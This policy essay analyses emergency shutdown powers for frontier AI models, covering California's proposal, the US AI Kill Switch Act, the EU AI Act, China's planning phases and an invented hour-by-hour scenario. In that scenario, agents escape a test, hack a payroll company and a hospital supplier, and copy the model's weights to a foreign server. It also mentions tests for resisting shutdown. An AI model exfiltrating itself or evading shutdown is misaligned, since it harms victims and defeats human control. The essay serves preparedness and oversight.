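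A government that lacks the right power to act on a warning may use one that fits poorly, as the United States did with export controls. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’* quotes a statement in which two members of Congress say the Commerce Department used these controls to restrict access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their cyber capabilities. Export controls mainly limit what foreigners can get, so they are poorly suited to stopping a model that is misbehaving in a Californian data centre.

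CSET points out that NIST's voluntary risk framework already advises against further development or deployment while catastrophic risks are present. CSET suggests that Congress could back that advice with a time-limited power to halt a dangerous system if the company won't stop.

### Early access for defenders

Early access lets the people who protect computer systems use a dangerous model before anyone else can. CSET proposed that Congress could require developers to offer a model with sophisticated hacking abilities first to the defenders of critical infrastructure. Anthropic did something similar by choice when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations. A rule could work like this:

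1. The developer and the government choose the organisations, starting with those whose failure would hurt the most people.
2. The organisations use the model on the developer's servers, so that none of them holds a copy.
3. They report the flaws they find to the companies that make the software.
4. Those companies repair the flaws, and users install the repairs.
5. The developer releases the model more widely.

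Giving accounts to more organisations raises the chance that an attacker gets to use one. If each organisation has a 1% chance of letting this happen, the chance of at least one such leak is about 10% with 10 organisations and about 40% with 50. But a short list leaves out small hospitals and water companies, which have the weakest defences. To help protect small users without giving them accounts, the developer can search widely used software itself and send the results to the software's makers.

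Repairs can also take longer than the time available. If defenders find 2,000 serious flaws and software makers fix 100 a week, the work takes 20 weeks. An open model of equal ability might arrive after four months, when about 270 flaws would remain. Makers should therefore fix the worst flaws first. Officials should check how many users have installed the repairs, because a hospital may wait months to update a machine it can't switch off.

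Early access works less well against biological risks, because defenders can't patch the human immune system and a vaccine takes far longer to develop than a software update. The most useful early recipients would probably be the companies that make DNA to order, which could improve their screening for suspicious orders.

### California's proposed emergency power

California's November 2026 report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, proposes the strongest response of the five. The proposal is only a recommendation, and California has no power today to order an AI model shut down in an emergency. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* summarises how the power would work:

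- **Evidence:** officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that humans will lose control.
- **Choice of measure:** they would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat.
- **Court review:** the order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it and ask a court to suspend it temporarily.
- **End of the order:** officials would have to withdraw it when the imminent danger had passed.
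- **Inquiry:** Cal OES, the state's emergency office, would investigate every order, identify lessons and update its safety guidance.

State officials would decide, but only if the company had not dealt with the problem itself. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes a power to use when companies refuse to contain a model. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* adds cases where the company is unable to act. Developers would also have to prepare containment plans with their cloud providers, covering how to halt training, disable agents and restrict access. Independent testers would regularly check that a model can't resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers.

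The design is good, but the bill that creates the power will have to settle several details. It should name the official who decides and a deputy, because an emergency may start outside working hours. It could also set different evidence standards for different measures. Requiring compelling evidence makes sense for shutting down a whole model, but that evidence may take days to gather, so reasonable suspicion could be enough for a 24-hour block on an agent's outside connections.

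The least-restrictive rule requires officials to know their options in advance. If Alder, the large developer in the invented examples above, can disable its agents while leaving its chatbot running, the containment plan should record that, along with how long it takes and which customers it affects. Otherwise the company may claim during the emergency that it has to shut everything down, or that it can't shut anything down.

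The inquiry also has a weakness, because Cal OES will be investigating its own advice if it advises on whether to issue an order. An outside reviewer would be better placed to criticise an unnecessary shutdown or one that came too late.

A bill is unlikely to pass before 2027. Legislators were due to meet for about two hours on 7 December and then break until 4 January, when Xavier Becerra becomes governor, according to KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026). Governor Newsom said on 1 December that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report and that he would issue an executive order to speed up the administrative work, according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). The order can prepare agencies, but it can't give the state the shutdown power that the report says needs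 legislation.

### The federal bill and the European power

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would create a similar federal power. According to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out any order itself, since the government would have no direct access to its servers. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and records, which an inquiry would need. It could also be required to move customers to a backup or an earlier version, so that services that depend on the model keep running during a shutdown.

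Article 93 of the EU AI Act already allows the Commission to have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission may first hold talks with the developer and make any commitments the developer offers binding.

| | California's proposal | AI Kill Switch Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Recommendation | Bill in a House committee | Commission can enforce it since August 2026 |
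| Trigger | Imminent catastrophe, or a serious risk of losing control | Listed kinds of lost control, or unintended conduct that causes 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Necessary and appropriate |
| Who decides | State officials | The Homeland Security secretary, after consulting commerce and intelligence officials | European Commission |
| Strongest measure | Halt the model | Shut down the model | Withdraw or recall it from the market |
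| Escape from an internal test | Probably covered, since containment plans include training | Excluded | Doubtful if the model was never on the EU market |

The federal bill's exclusion for testing is hard to defend. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Yet the bill might not have covered that attack, which began in a test with an unreleased model. Congress could exclude behaviour that stays inside a test and still cover agents that leave it.

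The Commission's power suits a model that is unsafe to sell. If Alder's public model gave novices real help with a pathogen, the Commission could keep it off the European market, and Alder would lose European customers if it refused to comply. But taking the model off the market doesn't stop the developer from running it elsewhere, and talks with the developer could take days, which is too long in an emergency.

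### Planning in four phases

China's Emergency Response Law divides emergencies into four phases, which gives planners a ready-made structure. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* describes how TC260, a national standards committee, applied the same phases to generative AI in guidelines issued in September 2025. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. The right-hand column below gives examples of what each phase could involve for a frontier model.

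| Phase | Example |
|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | The developer sets capability thresholds and rehearses a shutdown; the government names who can order one |
| Monitoring and early warning | The developer tests on a schedule and watches its agents; a government institute repeats the key tests |
| Response and rescue | The developer isolates the model; officials warn victims and order more if needed |
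| Recovery and reconstruction | Victims restore their systems; investigators look for surviving copies; officials change the plan |

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* argues that developers' safety frameworks fit the first two phases, and compares them to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. This is a fair account of what frameworks can do, and it means others must handle the last two phases. A framework might commit a company to stronger security at a threshold, but it won't determine who calls a hospital in an emergency.

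China has gone further than most governments in treating AI as a possible emergency. Its February 2025 national plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. A framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. But that framework is voluntary, and Chinese rules still deal mostly with harmful content and ordinary security problems, so the structure they provide for handling a catastrophe is largely untested.

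Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must define at least one tier of risk above anything current models can do and estimate when they might pass their highest tier. Officials can then plan for the next level of danger before models reach it.

### How ready governments are

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed how prepared 24 countries were, using 22 indicators in six dimensions and public information up to 31 August 2026. They looked for arrangements outsiders could verify, such as laws, institutions, standards and incident reporting. They warn against treating the results as a ranking.

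Most countries did better on institutions than on evaluation, verification or accountability. At most seven of the 24 countries (fewer than 30%) had reasonably stable arrangements for controlling how AI systems are deployed, or for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses. Emergency response and reviews after incidents were also among the clearest gaps.

A response depends on these capacities, so the typical country has an office that could receive a warning but little that would help it act. However, a country with a detailed plan that nobody has rehearsed may score well on the assessment. The assessment also leaves out military AI, and its cut-off date came before California's and Australia's proposals.

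### An escape, hour by hour

Suppose that at 02:00 one night in December 2026, Alder finds that agents from an internal test have broken into the servers of a payroll company in Ohio and a hospital supplier in Germany. The agents run on Alder's own chips, but one has copied the model's weights to a rented server in a third country.

| Time | What happens | Who may order what | Where it stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
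| 02:00 | Alder phones Cal OES and both victims | Alder can stop its own agents; Cal OES can't order it to | State law may not require the call, because nobody is hurt |
| 03:00 | Alder cuts the agents off from its chips | Alder needs no order | The copy abroad keeps running |
| 05:00 | Alder asks the foreign hosting company to suspend the server | The host can agree; only its own country's authorities can compel it | The night staff want a court order |
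| 09:00 | Cal OES briefs the governor and federal agencies | The US cybersecurity agency can advise private companies, and German authorities can help the supplier | Nobody has a contact in the third country |
| 14:00 | The copy locks a German hospital's records, and surgeons postpone operations | Police can investigate | Alder may still have no duty to report |
| 20:00 | California's attorney general asks a judge for an emergency order | The judge can order Alder to keep its agents off | Alder has already done so, and the order doesn't bind the host |

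The duty is missing at 14:00 because of how SB 53 is worded. In the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, a developer must give urgent notice when "a critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. So a lawyer could argue that the urgent duty doesn't begin until someone has been hurt or killed, unless the model also deceived Alder in a way that meets the law's separate test. Legislators could fix this by applying the urgent duty to any loss of control that threatens life.

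California's proposed power would have helped most at 02:00 if Alder had refused to act, perhaps because the same model earned $5 million a day from customers and managers wanted to wait for a full diagnosis. The state could then have ordered Alder to stop the agents while leaving the public chatbot running. Since Alder cooperated, an order would have added little, and it wouldn't have reached the copy abroad.

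Preparation could have prevented that copy. Barnett estimates that the weights of the leading open models take up around one terabyte. If Alder's were the same size, an agent could send them out in a little over two hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Limiting outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to a hundredth of that speed would stretch the transfer to more than nine days. Setting that limit in November would have done more good than having an official who could sign a shutdown order in ten minutes.

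If Alder had published the weights a month earlier, nobody could have shut the model down. Officials could still have asked websites to remove the files, warned likely victims and pursued the people running the attacks, but thousands of copies might have remained on private machines. According to Al Bayan, California's report acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable.

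### Abuse, false alarms and late orders

A government could use a shutdown power against companies it dislikes. This fear is realistic, given how the Pentagon treated Anthropic in their dispute over autonomous weapons. California's safeguards partly address it, because an official who must produce compelling evidence, choose the mildest measure and face a judge will find it harder to punish a critic.

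But the order would stay in force while the court considered a challenge, and a month offline could ruin a company that later won its case. Officials would also decide when the danger had passed, so they could prolong an order. CSET's idea of a time limit would help. For example, an order might expire after 72 hours unless a judge renewed it, so the burden of proof would stay on the government.

False alarms are likely because dangerous models are rare and tests are sometimes wrong. How much this matters depends on the cost of the response. Suppose a disaster would do $5 billion in damage. Disabling Alder's agents for three days would cost those affected $10 million and have an 80% chance of preventing the disaster. Shutting down the whole model would cost $150 million and certainly prevent it.

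| Chance of disaster if nobody acts | Expected net benefit of disabling the agents | Expected net benefit of a full shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −$6 million | −$145 million |
| 1% | $30 million | −$100 million |
| 5% | $190 million | $100 million |
| 20% | $790 million | $850 million |

On these invented figures, disabling the agents is worthwhile once the chance of disaster passes 0.25%, but a full shutdown is the better choice only above 14%. The least-restrictive rule therefore greatly reduces the harm from false alarms, and officials who can only shut down everything or do nothing will tend to act too late or too often. The calculation leaves out people a shutdown might harm, such as patients whose doctors rely on the model, which is another reason to require a backup.

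The strongest of the three objections is that orders would come too late. The scenario supports this, since the copy escaped before anyone in government knew about it. Containment tests and limits on outgoing traffic partly answer the objection because they don't depend on an official's decision. Orders are also more useful before an escape, when a developer still controls every copy of a model that has just crossed a threshold and plans to train or release it.

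Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, has the same worry about the legislation. He thinks AI could begin doing essentially all the work of building its successors as early as summer 2027, so rules to slow this down would have to be in place within three to nine months. He considers California the government best placed to act, partly because companies couldn't move all their researchers out of the state within months, but he sees a court challenge as a real risk. His timetable is at the fast end of a very uncertain range. If he is wrong, California will have an emergency power some years before it needs one, which is a modest drawback if the safeguards are sound.

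### What governments could lose by waiting

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI development if they later decide they must. The plan he considers would prohibit training runs above a set amount of computation, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, restrict research that would undermine the limit, and let countries inspect one another. He lists 15 ways governments could lose that option and judges how hard each would be to undo.

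| How hard to reverse | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Almost impossible | 5 | Better training methods; the development or release of a catastrophically dangerous model |
| Difficult | 6 | Chips that nobody can track; a society that has come to depend on AI |
| Reversible | 4 | States that refuse inspections; companies with too much political influence |

Training a model is hard to undo because software is easy to copy. Barnett argues that even if a company deleted every copy, it might be unable to prove this to a rival country. He recommends taking precautions early, while they are relatively easy, because nobody can tell in advance when the last chance to act will pass.

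The argument is persuasive for inexpensive steps that keep options open, such as recording where large numbers of chips go and protecting model weights from theft. It is weaker for the whole plan, because restricting research and moving privately owned chips into monitored sites would be expensive and intrusive, and governments could abuse those powers. Barnett accepts that his measures are less useful to a government that relies mainly on liability or company reports. For such a government, the important lesson is that a warning is more useful before a developer publishes a model's weights, when all five responses are available, than afterwards, when mostly defence is left.

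No country can slow down alone for long, since it may fall behind its rivals. The United States and China took a small step toward acting together in September 2026. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the US announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

If the rented server in the scenario were in China and the copied model attacked a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing might mistake the attack for an American government operation. Washington could use the channel to explain that a company had lost control of a model and to identify the server, which the Chinese authorities could then switch off. The channel gives neither government any power over the other's companies, and Washington can only pass on what Alder has reported. The channel could also fail for simple reasons,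 such as a missing translator or a duty officer who doesn't know whom to wake. The two governments could find such problems by sending a mock incident report through it twice a year.
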